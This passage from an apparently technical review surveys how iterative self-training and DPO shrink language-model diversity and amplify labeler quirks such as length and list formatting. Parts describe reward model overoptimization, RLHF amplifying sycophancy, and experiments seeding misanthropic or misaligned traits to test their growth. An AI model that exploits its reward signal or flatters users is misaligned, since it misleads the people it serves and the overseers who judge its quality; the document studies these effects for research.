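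The ninefold drop resembles the fading pressure of proportional selection but must have a different cause. DPO does not use the size of the score gap, so two very different texts with nearly equal scores still produce a full-sized update. The update shrinks when the texts are similar, because their probabilities depend on the shared parameters in nearly the same way. A policy with a separate parameter for each response would not show this effect.

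Shrinking score gaps can still weaken rank-based selection because they cause more ties and labeling mistakes. Suppose the judge's error in comparing two responses is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the original gap. The judge picks the better response 98% of the time at first, but only 59% of the time after the gap shrinks ninefold. In a binary tournament, the best type's initial growth factor would fall from 1.95 to 1.18 per round.

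These causes affect diversity differently. Ties and near-identical texts slow training, so the remaining variety is fairly likely to survive. Noisy labels on dissimilar texts keep the updates large but make their direction increasingly random, so drift can keep removing variety after useful selection has nearly stopped. Wang and colleagues found that scores and representations converged together, so their finding doesn't separate the causes. Comparing pairs with equal score gaps but different degrees of similarity could separate them.

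One remedy draws the two sides of each preference pair from different stages of training. The current and initial models each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The lowest-scoring response becomes the loser, and the current model's best response becomes the provisional winner. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If one of the future model's responses scores higher than the provisional winner, that response replaces it. The current model then trains again on the improved pairs.

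Two rounds of this method, with two DPO runs each, raised the win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of the standard loop. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. Using the past model without the future one gave 29.1% after four rounds, so rejected responses from the past model accounted for almost all of the gain in the unadjusted win rate. The advantage was much smaller on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 33.7% compared with 32.9%.

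The method also beat the standard loop when a separate model judged the responses, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on self-judgment. Rejected responses from earlier rounds restore the contrast within each pair, but not necessarily the variety among the current model's responses, which can grow more alike even as the model keeps moving away from its starting point.

### Preferences that follow the output

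People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this feedback to the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed, in which users repeatedly pick one of $K$ samples. They describe each sample $x$ by a feature vector $\varphi(x)$ of length 1 and users' preferences by a vector $w_t$. The reward is the inner product $w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$, and users pick a sample with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r}$, where $\tau$ controls how decisive they are. After each round, preferences move toward the average features of the new model's output:

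$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)].$$

The rate $a$ sets how quickly users adapt. If $a$ is 1 and each category of output has its own independent feature, a category's reward equals its current share of the output. This is the same agreement reward as in Hwang and Hwang's model, but without any vote counting. The loop could also describe an AI judge if training shifts the judge's standards toward the model's own style.

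When the loop trains only on picked samples, any single output can become a stable end state, provided no other output has the same features. In that state, the model produces only that output, and users have come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to such a state if the model's output and users' preferences both start close enough to it. The final output can therefore depend on users' initial preferences, unlike in the loop with a fixed reward.

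Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference distribution removes this dependence and guarantees a single end state. The reference data acts much like Hwang and Hwang's mutation term. However, at $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, the proof holds only if picked samples make up no more than about one ten-billionth of the training data.

In practice, much less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues trained an image generator for 20 rounds on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When users initially preferred airplanes and all the training data came from users' picks, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. An initial preference for cats raised the share of cats instead. When 90% of the data were real images, the classes stayed close to equal under either initial preference.

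These runs are weak evidence about changing preferences, because the preferences barely changed. With an adaptation rate of 0.01, the initial preference vector kept 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for airplanes would probably produce nearly the same collapse, as it did in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. Wei and colleagues report that other adaptation rates mainly changed how fast preferences moved and that the lock-in remained. A better test would start with users who have no favorite and a model that produces one class slightly more often, so that any lock-in would have to come from the feedback.

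## Experiments that measure diversity round by round

Experimenters measure diversity by sampling several responses to the same prompt and scoring how much they differ, because they cannot list every response a language model might give.

### The measures

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Unique sequences of $n$ words, usually as a share of all such sequences in the samples | Counts paraphrases of one idea as variety |
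| Embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts | Treats responses to the same prompt as similar even when their ideas differ |
| Distinct equations | Unique equations as a share of all equations in a set of math solutions | Ignores reasoning in words |
| Token entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Counts alternative wordings and ignores response length |
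| Pass@k | Share of problems with at least one correct answer among $k$ samples | Ignores variety among correct answers and gives credit for lucky guesses |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a case where the first two measures disagree. During post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, one model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Its n-gram score on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

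Embedding distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, compared with about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity therefore comes from sharing a prompt. A change over training rounds is easier to interpret than a single score, because the prompts stay the same.

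Average token entropy can be misleading when response length changes. If responses grow from 200 tokens with 0.5 bits of entropy per token to 600 tokens with 0.2 bits per token, the average falls by more than half, but the total rises from 100 bits to 120.

Pass@k is most informative when reported with pass@1. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has an even chance of solving every problem, so its pass@16 is above 99.9%. The second always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, so its pass@16 is 50%.

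A language model can also label the idea in each response, which avoids counting paraphrases as different ideas but depends on accurate labels. *R-Diverse* (2026) used a model to judge questions from R-Zero, a system that writes its own training questions, and found that the share of new questions classed as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the iterations. *REI* (2026) tracks token entropy, wording and categories of ideas separately. In its replay of a search for ideas, methods like GRPO kept returning to one family of ideas after exhausting that family's best directions.

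### Five rounds with answer keys

Wu and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions, grade-school math, competition math and short programs. In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on reference solutions. In later rounds, the latest model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used answer keys to sort them into correct and incorrect. One version of the loop used fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and a third alternated between the two.

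Accuracy generally rose and then leveled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. The best gains over the first round ranged from 0.4 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the model, task and method.

The researchers measured diversity only for Mistral 7B. Distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for grade-school math, distinct equations all fell over the rounds in all three versions. They fell among correct and incorrect solutions separately, so the removal of wrong answers cannot fully explain the decline. The growing number of correct solutions could by itself lower the share of distinct equations among them, because larger sets contain more repeats. Incorrect solutions became rarer, which should have raised their share of distinct equations, but that share fell too.

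Iterative DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity, as measured by embedding distance, than fine-tuning on winners alone. It also improved accuracy on algebra problems after training on grade-school math, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

Wu and colleagues then examined the problems that later models solved and the first model had failed. They let the first model try each problem up to 64 times, and its pass rate approached 100% with more attempts. This is weak evidence on the commonsense questions, because each has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger evidence on math, where guessing rarely works. In evolutionary terms, selection had mostly made existing correct answers more common, with little need for new variants.

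Because the labels came from answer keys, the experiment shows that diversity can fall without a biased labeler. To measure how much of the fall comes from repeating the rounds, it would also need a control model trained for just as long on samples from the first model, like the one Pang and colleagues used when they measured accuracy.

### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates a model in many small steps, so experimenters can follow its entropy more closely than in a loop with five rounds. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems with checkable answers. They varied the number of updates per batch of samples. In another run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial level. The table gives averages over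 five math benchmarks.

| Training | Final token entropy | Accuracy of one sample | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy held near its initial level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

More updates per batch act like stronger selection per generation. Increasing the updates from one to four cut the final entropy by 85% and pass@64 by three points, while accuracy rose by less than one point. The run with the entropy bonus reached the same accuracy as the run with four updates but had about 17 times as much entropy, so the improvement did not require a large loss of entropy.

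Low entropy did not always mean that the model could solve fewer problems, either. Pass@64 on math rose after training in every row of the table. On coding and instruction-following benchmarks, which were not part of the training, average pass@64 fell from 55.3% to 52.5% with four updates per batch. It also fell, to 51.1%, in the run that held entropy up.

Entropy was 0.015 after training only on tokens from responses that scored at or above their group's average, and 0.88 after training only on tokens from responses that scored at or below it. Reinforcing high-scoring responses therefore caused most of the drop in entropy. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that DPO, which also trains on rejected responses, kept slightly more semantic diversity than fine-tuning on preferred responses alone.

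Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for the expected change in entropy $H$ after a small update. In its simplified form, which assumes that updates to different tokens don't interact, it is

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\bigr].$$

Here $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$, its reward relative to a baseline, and $L(a)$ is its log probability minus the average log probability. Entropy falls when the rewarded tokens are already likely and rises when they are unlikely.

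The two groups differ on how closely entropy tracks performance. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs whose entropy collapsed early ended with lower test accuracy than runs with steady entropy, especially on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Jin and colleagues found correlations ranging from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on instruction following. Correlations measured during training are hard to interpret because entropy and accuracy both change with time even if neither affects the other.

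Loss of diversity can also spread between problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once as reinforcement learning progressed. The model eventually solved fewer than the base model did with the same number of samples, and its answers became less diverse even on questions it had never solved. If all answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, selection cannot favor any of them. The loss of diversity on those questions must have come from training on other questions, which changed the shared parameters.

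### When accuracy collapses

A model can also lose the ability that training is supposed to improve. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and rewarded only programs that passed an automatic grader. In one 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero.

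Lin also chained ten runs of 20 steps each and repeated the chain with five random seeds. Within a run, pass@1 peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. About 78% of the drop came in a single step. GRPO produced a similar drop, from 37% to 20%, although its gains carried over better from one run to the next.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. In a test with three successive runs of 50 steps, the model with a fixed penalty ended the runs at 7%, 10% and 8%, while the model without one ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin's explanation is that the penalty tied each new run to the degraded model from the end of the previous one. Rolling references have this weakness because they carry over damage as well as improvement.

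Some of the average drop may be noise, because the peak is the highest of 20 readings and would exceed the last one even if the model did not change. The checkpoint from step 150 of the long run, which Lin classes as collapsed, still scored 41% at the start of a new run. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 81% to nearly zero, though that fall was seen in only one run.

Lin attributes the collapse to a narrowing of the policy but did not measure diversity. Selection is also a poor explanation, because mean fitness can only rise or stay level in the idealized models with a fixed reward, and here the rewarded quantity fell. Drift could lower it somewhat, but an abrupt loss of most working programs looks more like unstable optimization.

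### Released models

Most evidence about widely used models comes from their final versions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

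Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a similarity threshold of 0.8 is weak, since 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed it. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so this baseline does not explain all of their similarity. It is unknown how much of the similarity is unusual, because nobody collected human responses to the same requests.

Labeling responses by idea gives clearer evidence of how varied the responses to a single request are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The rest contained many rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

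Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes used, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. That collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms and topics, so the comparison is rough. The models still used many words and rhymes that had become uncommon, and even the least varied model rhymed almost 3,800 different words.

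Researchers who test only the final version of a model cannot tell when it lost variety, or whether it had that variety to begin with. Karouzos and colleagues came closer to answering these questions by studying Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored.

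| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity in both full versions came from fine-tuning on example responses, before DPO began. The Think examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples had more varied sources. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct version, which had more left after fine-tuning.

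Part of the loss of diversity came from the removal of wrong answers. When only correct responses were compared, 83% of the loss remained on a test of instruction following and 57% to 64% on math, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests. On grade-school math, the base model and the Think version both solved at least 94% of problems within 16 attempts, although their single-attempt accuracies were 56% and 93%, respectively. Wu and colleagues' first model could also solve problems over several attempts that it often missed in one.

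The variants trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 50% to 61% on grade-school math, close to the base model's 56%, so training had barely changed the model on that task. Little selection may have taken place there, which makes these variants weak evidence that selection does little damage to diversity.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of repeated rounds. Each stage of Olmo 3 changes the data and the training method together, and its DPO stage uses a prepared set of preference pairs instead of fresh samples from each successive model. An experiment that isolates this effect would have to train several copies of the same checkpoint and vary only how often they generate new responses.

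### The shape of the curves

Theory predicts that selection reduces diversity fastest in the early rounds, when there is most variation to remove, for some measures of diversity but not others. The table shows what happens to 256 responses that start out equally common, with evenly spaced rewards, under ideal selection without mutation or drift. The last column is for proportional selection and the others are for binary tournaments.

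| Round | Reward variance remaining | Entropy (bits) | Pairs of samples that differ | Entropy under proportional selection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 7.7 | 99% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 32% | 7.1 | 99% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 12% | 6.3 | 98% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4 | 94% | 6.6 |
| 8 | Almost 0% | 1.5 | 54% | 6.1 |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.1 | 4% | 5.9 |

Under tournaments, reward variance falls mostly in the first three rounds. Entropy falls by nearly one bit per round for most of the run, while the chance that two samples differ barely changes until round five and then drops sharply. The same process can therefore show an early, steady or late loss of diversity, depending on the measure used.

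Entropy can rise at first. If a favored kind of response grows from 5% to 50% of the output, the entropy of the split between that kind and all others rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, and it falls only after the favored kind passes 50%. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports an initial rise during iterative DPO in the branching factor, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs. The rise occurred as planted traits grew more common and sentences became much shorter.

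The measured curves also vary. Jin and colleagues saw token entropy fall sharply at the start of training, and it dipped early even in the run with an entropy bonus. Petrenko and colleagues saw early collapse with some algorithms and steady entropy with others. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, diversity kept falling over several rounds. *DIVE* (2025), which tests a remedy for the loss, likewise found that ordinary iterative training fell further behind on six diversity measures with each iteration.

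Even a steep early loss of diversity would be weak evidence for selection, because drift also removes the most variety at the start. Each generation of random copying removes, on average, a constant fraction of what remains. In Olmo 3, the largest loss came from fine-tuning on examples, which did not rank any of the model's own responses. Software can also make the loss steeper. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to 16 bits biases a common limit on update size in a way that lowers entropy.

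The decline in later rounds is more useful for telling the selection rules apart. In the example above, tournaments and proportional selection both remove 0.3 bits in the first round, but by the fifth, tournaments leave 4.4 bits and proportional selection leaves 6.6. Testing for that difference would require measuring entropy over whole responses in every round, but these experiments mostly tracked token entropy or the similarity of samples.

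## Experiments on the growth of labeler errors and seeded traits

The same round of selection can make responses better, more alike and more biased, because a labeler's score mixes quality with error. How fast a bias grows depends on how much it contributes to the differences between scores and on how easily the model learns it.

### What the next model inherits

Suppose a labeler's score for a response is $q+b+e$. Quality $q$ is what the score should measure. The quirk $b$ is a systematic error, such as a bonus for length. The noise $e$ is random error unrelated to any feature of the text.

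Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S.$$

The selection differential $S$ is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability $h^2$ is the fraction of the variance that offspring inherit, and $R$ is the resulting rise in the next generation's average.

If the three parts of the score are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, then scores have a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The best of four responses scores, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so its lead $S$ is 1.26. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance.

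| Part of the score | Variance | Winner's lead | Gain in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Quirk | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |

Selection acts on quality, quirk and luck, but the next model inherits only quality and quirk, because luck in one comparison doesn't repeat in the next. Heritability is 1.25/1.5, or 83%, and the average score rises by 1.05 if the model learns everything it can from the winners. Pairing the best response with the worst, as DPO does, doubles the contrast but leaves the ratio of quality to quirk at four to one.

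A gain of 0.21 is 0.42 of the quirk's standard deviation. If the variances stayed the same for five rounds, the average response would show the quirk more strongly than 98% of the original responses did. Quality would have improved even more, so the change might not show in overall benchmark scores.

Heritability can also differ between the quirk and quality. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is usually easier for a model to change its formatting than to improve its content. If training passed on all of the quirk's lead but only a quarter of quality's lead, both would rise by 0.21.

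Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result that doesn't need normal distributions. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded trait $g$. One ideal round of training with reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the trait's average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]},$$

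where both terms refer to responses from the reference model. This has the same form as the selection part of Price's equation. For best-of-$N$ sampling the change is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, F^{N-1})$, where $F$ is the fraction of responses that score no higher. A trait therefore grows if responses with large weights tend to have it, even if the labeler never rewards the trait itself.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that have it. Other things being equal, a trait present in half of the responses changes about 25 times as fast as one present in 1%. A rare quirk can therefore go unnoticed in the early rounds.

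Stronger selection can reverse the direction of change. Suppose that responses correcting the user all earn a reward of 0.5, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and 5% earn 3. Agreeing responses have a lower average reward, 0.15, and weak selection with $\beta=10$ makes them rarer. Stronger selection with $\beta=1$ gives the few high-reward responses enough weight to make agreement more common. In experiments with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored sycophancy and that the difference in reward predicted which way behavior drifted.

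### When responses are almost equally good

If a fixed reward model scores one of two equally good responses 0.01 higher because it is longer, it labels the longer one as preferred every time, and DPO treats that pair like any other. Fresh noise in each comparison would weaken the influence of this length bias, but a fixed reward model adds none.

Near-ties should become more common as training removes bad responses. Suppose the variance in quality falls from 1 to 0.05 while the variances of the quirk and the noise stay the same. The top-ranked of four responses now exceeds the average by only 0.07 in quality, but by 0.35 in the quirk, up from 0.21. Ranking selects equally hard on the variation that remains, so when quality varies less, more of the selection falls on the quirk.

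Under exponential weighting, by contrast, each part gains its own variance divided by $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that matches best-of-4 in the first case still raises the quirk by 0.21 in the second. GRPO, whose selection pressure doesn't fade either, resembles ranking here. The prediction depends on the policy keeping its variety in the quirk. Tournaments use up that variety too, which is why exponential weighting eventually produced the greater rise in length in the Gaussian example.

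### Seeded traits without a labeler

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests whether models inherit traits when no labeler is involved. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice.

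GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait on a scale from 1 to 100, with 12 test prompts per trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. They compared three kinds of training: imitation of chat responses, imitation of free-form documents, and DPO.

| Training | Start of each cycle | Result |
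|---|---|---|
| Chat responses | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded, with a few fragile cases of growth |
| Documents | Initial model | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Documents | Previous model | No clear growth |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no growth |
| DPO | Previous model | Strong growth for bliss and lucky, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

Imitation doesn't select between better and worse outputs, so $S$ is zero and the breeder's equation predicts no growth. The cases where a trait grew anyway look partly like drift. In one chat experiment, the lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle had 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, as drift theory predicts for larger samples.

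The researchers also reran the chat experiments that had shown growth, using new random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original seeded model, but in only one of 170 that retrained it. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43 recurrences, in only 60 reruns, so chance does not explain all of the growth. The low count for retrained models is hard to interpret because many of them never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, adding two seed examples could turn a barely visible trait into a strong one.

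The tendency of seeded traits to fade can be reconciled with *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which treats self-training as iterated learning, a process in which each learner's data come from the previous learner. The paper cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that such chains steadily amplify the learner's prior biases, provided that the model's learning approximates Bayesian inference. A seeded trait is not one of the initial model's own biases, so those biases should gradually displace it if every cycle returns to that model.

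Only DPO from the previous model reliably amplified traits. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. In each pair, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Seeding barely raised the measured trait, but in some runs the trait later reached an extreme. A difference too small for the judge to detect was apparently enough to start the amplification.

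The pairs always favored recent output over initial output, with no reward model choosing between them, so every round rewarded whatever the model had acquired since the start. The researchers intended this to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. The experiment shows that DPO can compound a trait over rounds, but it probably overstates the growth of a quirk that makes up only a small part of a labeler's score. Growth also occurred when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back, but this setup still guarantees that training pushes the model away from older output.

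The trait hardly grew without inheritance, when each cycle restarted from the initial model, even though the preference pairs still favored it. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the score stopped rising after the second cycle. Continued training without preference pairs was also not enough to make the trait grow, at least in the document experiment.

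Amplification usually damaged the text. The luckiest chat model ended up writing little except strings of emoji. Under continued DPO, sentences became very short, though the judge still rated most responses as coherent. In three runs with weak penalties, coherence fell sharply, and the spread of the model's output, which had been rising, fell with it. Such damage might alert a developer to the problem, though the experiments used small models and datasets.

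### A planted preference for lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues put the bias in the labeler instead. They trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs, after removing responses that used the format being tested. They then measured its bias on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for the format. This model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about a hundred biased pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised that rate to 71.5%. With 0.7%, the model preferred lists 77.5% of the time and bold text 88% of the time.

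They then used a reward model with both biases to label five responses to each prompt, and trained a language model on the best and worst. One version used all 60,000 prompts in a single round. Another split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, with new responses and an updated reference model each time.

After one round, the iterative version used lists and bold text about as much as the single-round version did after training on three times as many prompts, and later rounds took it well beyond that level. Repeating the loop therefore added a lot of bias, while more data from the starting model added little. Because it includes this control, of the kind Pang and colleagues used for accuracy, the experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations that iteration itself amplifies a labeler's quirk. It does not separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the rolling reference.

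A quirk can grow from a small initial bias. In a separate single-round experiment on a model that already favored bold text and lists, even the reward model without planted pairs increased the use of both. On the matched pairs, it preferred bold text only 57.5% of the time and lists only 51%. Some of the increase may have come from better responses that happened to contain lists, since selection also favors traits that accompany quality.

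### Growth in length

Length is the most studied quirk, because every response has a length and many labelers favor long responses. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. PairRM, a small ranking model, chose the winners from sets of candidate responses. The trained model's responses averaged 1,623 characters when the candidates came from other models and 2,198 when they were its own. The prompts and labeler were the same, so the difference came from the source of the candidates.

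Further rounds improved performance but made responses much longer. Shen and colleagues suspect that the added length is partly due to the similarity of self-generated candidates. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between winning and losing responses was 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 when other models did. PairRM has more trouble ranking such similar responses by quality, but DPO still trains the model to favor one over the other. A small preference for length should decide many comparisons under these conditions.

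Their remedy changes the loss so that a pair counts for more when the reference model already favors the winner. It produced shorter responses at similar performance, but this only weakly supports their explanation. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so the new loss also tends to give short winners more weight, and part of its benefit may come from acting as a length penalty.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report much larger growth. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with a fixed reward model, and its average response length on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 1,376 characters to about 5,600. In another version, they added a length penalty from the second round on.

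| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| Three rounds without penalty | About 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

The first two win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. Even without the penalty, the length-controlled win rate more than doubled, so quality and length increased together, as the breeder's equation predicts. But DPO on the first round's data alone had reached 22.1% on Arena-Hard, so the later rounds made the model worse on that test while lengthening its responses.

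The penalty adds 0.02 times the difference in length, in tokens, to the quantity inside DPO's logistic function. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the penalty lowers the pair's gradient factor at the start of a round from 0.5 to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.88, so the pair counts about seven times as much.

A penalty solves only the problem that the designer has identified. With the penalty in place, accuracy on grade-school math still fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Penalties have also had much smaller effects in other experiments. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), iterative DPO produced responses with an average length of 1,709, which one form of penalty reduced to 1,689 and another to 1,613. Responses in that experiment were much shorter before any penalty,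 so there was less excess length to remove.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* shows how a model's own scores can contribute to growth in response length. When the model's DPO log ratio served as the reward, winners in the first batch of new pairs averaged 1,031 characters longer than losers. Training on such pairs makes long responses more common in the next batch. With a length penalty in the reward, winners averaged 21 characters shorter than losers. Length also grew in some, but not all, of the self-judging experiments, in which a model grades its responses in words.

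### Discarding near-ties

A loop could also drop the pairs in which a quirk is most likely to decide the winner. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) computes each pair's margin, which is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's under the current model. It keeps the 70% of an existing preference dataset with the largest margins and replaces the other 30% with the largest-margin pairs from the model's own responses.

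They first tested the filter on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Filtering lowered the correlation between the trained model's implicit reward and response length, and the reward tracked GPT-4's quality scores as well as it did without filtering. Choosing pairs by the gap in GPT-4's scores did not lower the correlation with length. The researchers point out that GPT-4 tends to score long responses higher, so a large gap in its scores can reflect length as well as quality.

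After three rounds, the full method won 73.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while ordinary iterative DPO won 64.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 84.4% and 81.8%. When Ko and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 20% or 40% of the pairs, their method's advantage grew, which suggests the filter removes many wrong labels.

Random swaps test protection against noise, which doesn't bias a model in any consistent direction, but not against quirks. A filter based on the model's own margins could even entrench a quirk, because a model that has already learned to favor long responses will give large margins to pairs whose preferred response is long. To limit such self-bias, the method averages rewards from the last two rounds, with a weight of 0.3 on the older one. Moderate weights on the older round worked better than heavy ones. Performance dipped when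 self-generated pairs rose from two to three times the size of the original dataset, possibly because of model bias or repetitive data.

### Retraining the reward model

The amplified quirks described so far came from fixed labelers, a model's own scores, or pairs designed to favor recent output. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the reward model learns from new judgments every round. Overoptimization means that a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

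The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trainable reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels and used reinforcement learning to optimize the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

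Overoptimization shrank over the rounds. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth, setups that restarted the policy each round kept positive scores even at high divergence. New labels covered the kinds of responses that the previous policy had used to exploit its reward model, so the next reward model was less likely to overrate them. In terms of the breeder's equation, the quirk's variance shrank or its direction changed before its effect could accumulate over many rounds.

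Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of that advantage came from having more training data. But fresh labels also helped without a larger dataset, since reward models trained only on the newest labels, or on a mixed sample of constant size, did much better than the first round's model. Averaging the successive reward models added little at the smaller model size, but at the larger size some combinations did almost as well as pooling.

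The gains leveled off after three rounds in most setups. After four rounds, every setup still had a gap between the trained reward model and the gold model.

Fresh labels did not always correct overoptimization. The most robust policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A policy that used the same rule for combining labels but restarted each time improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

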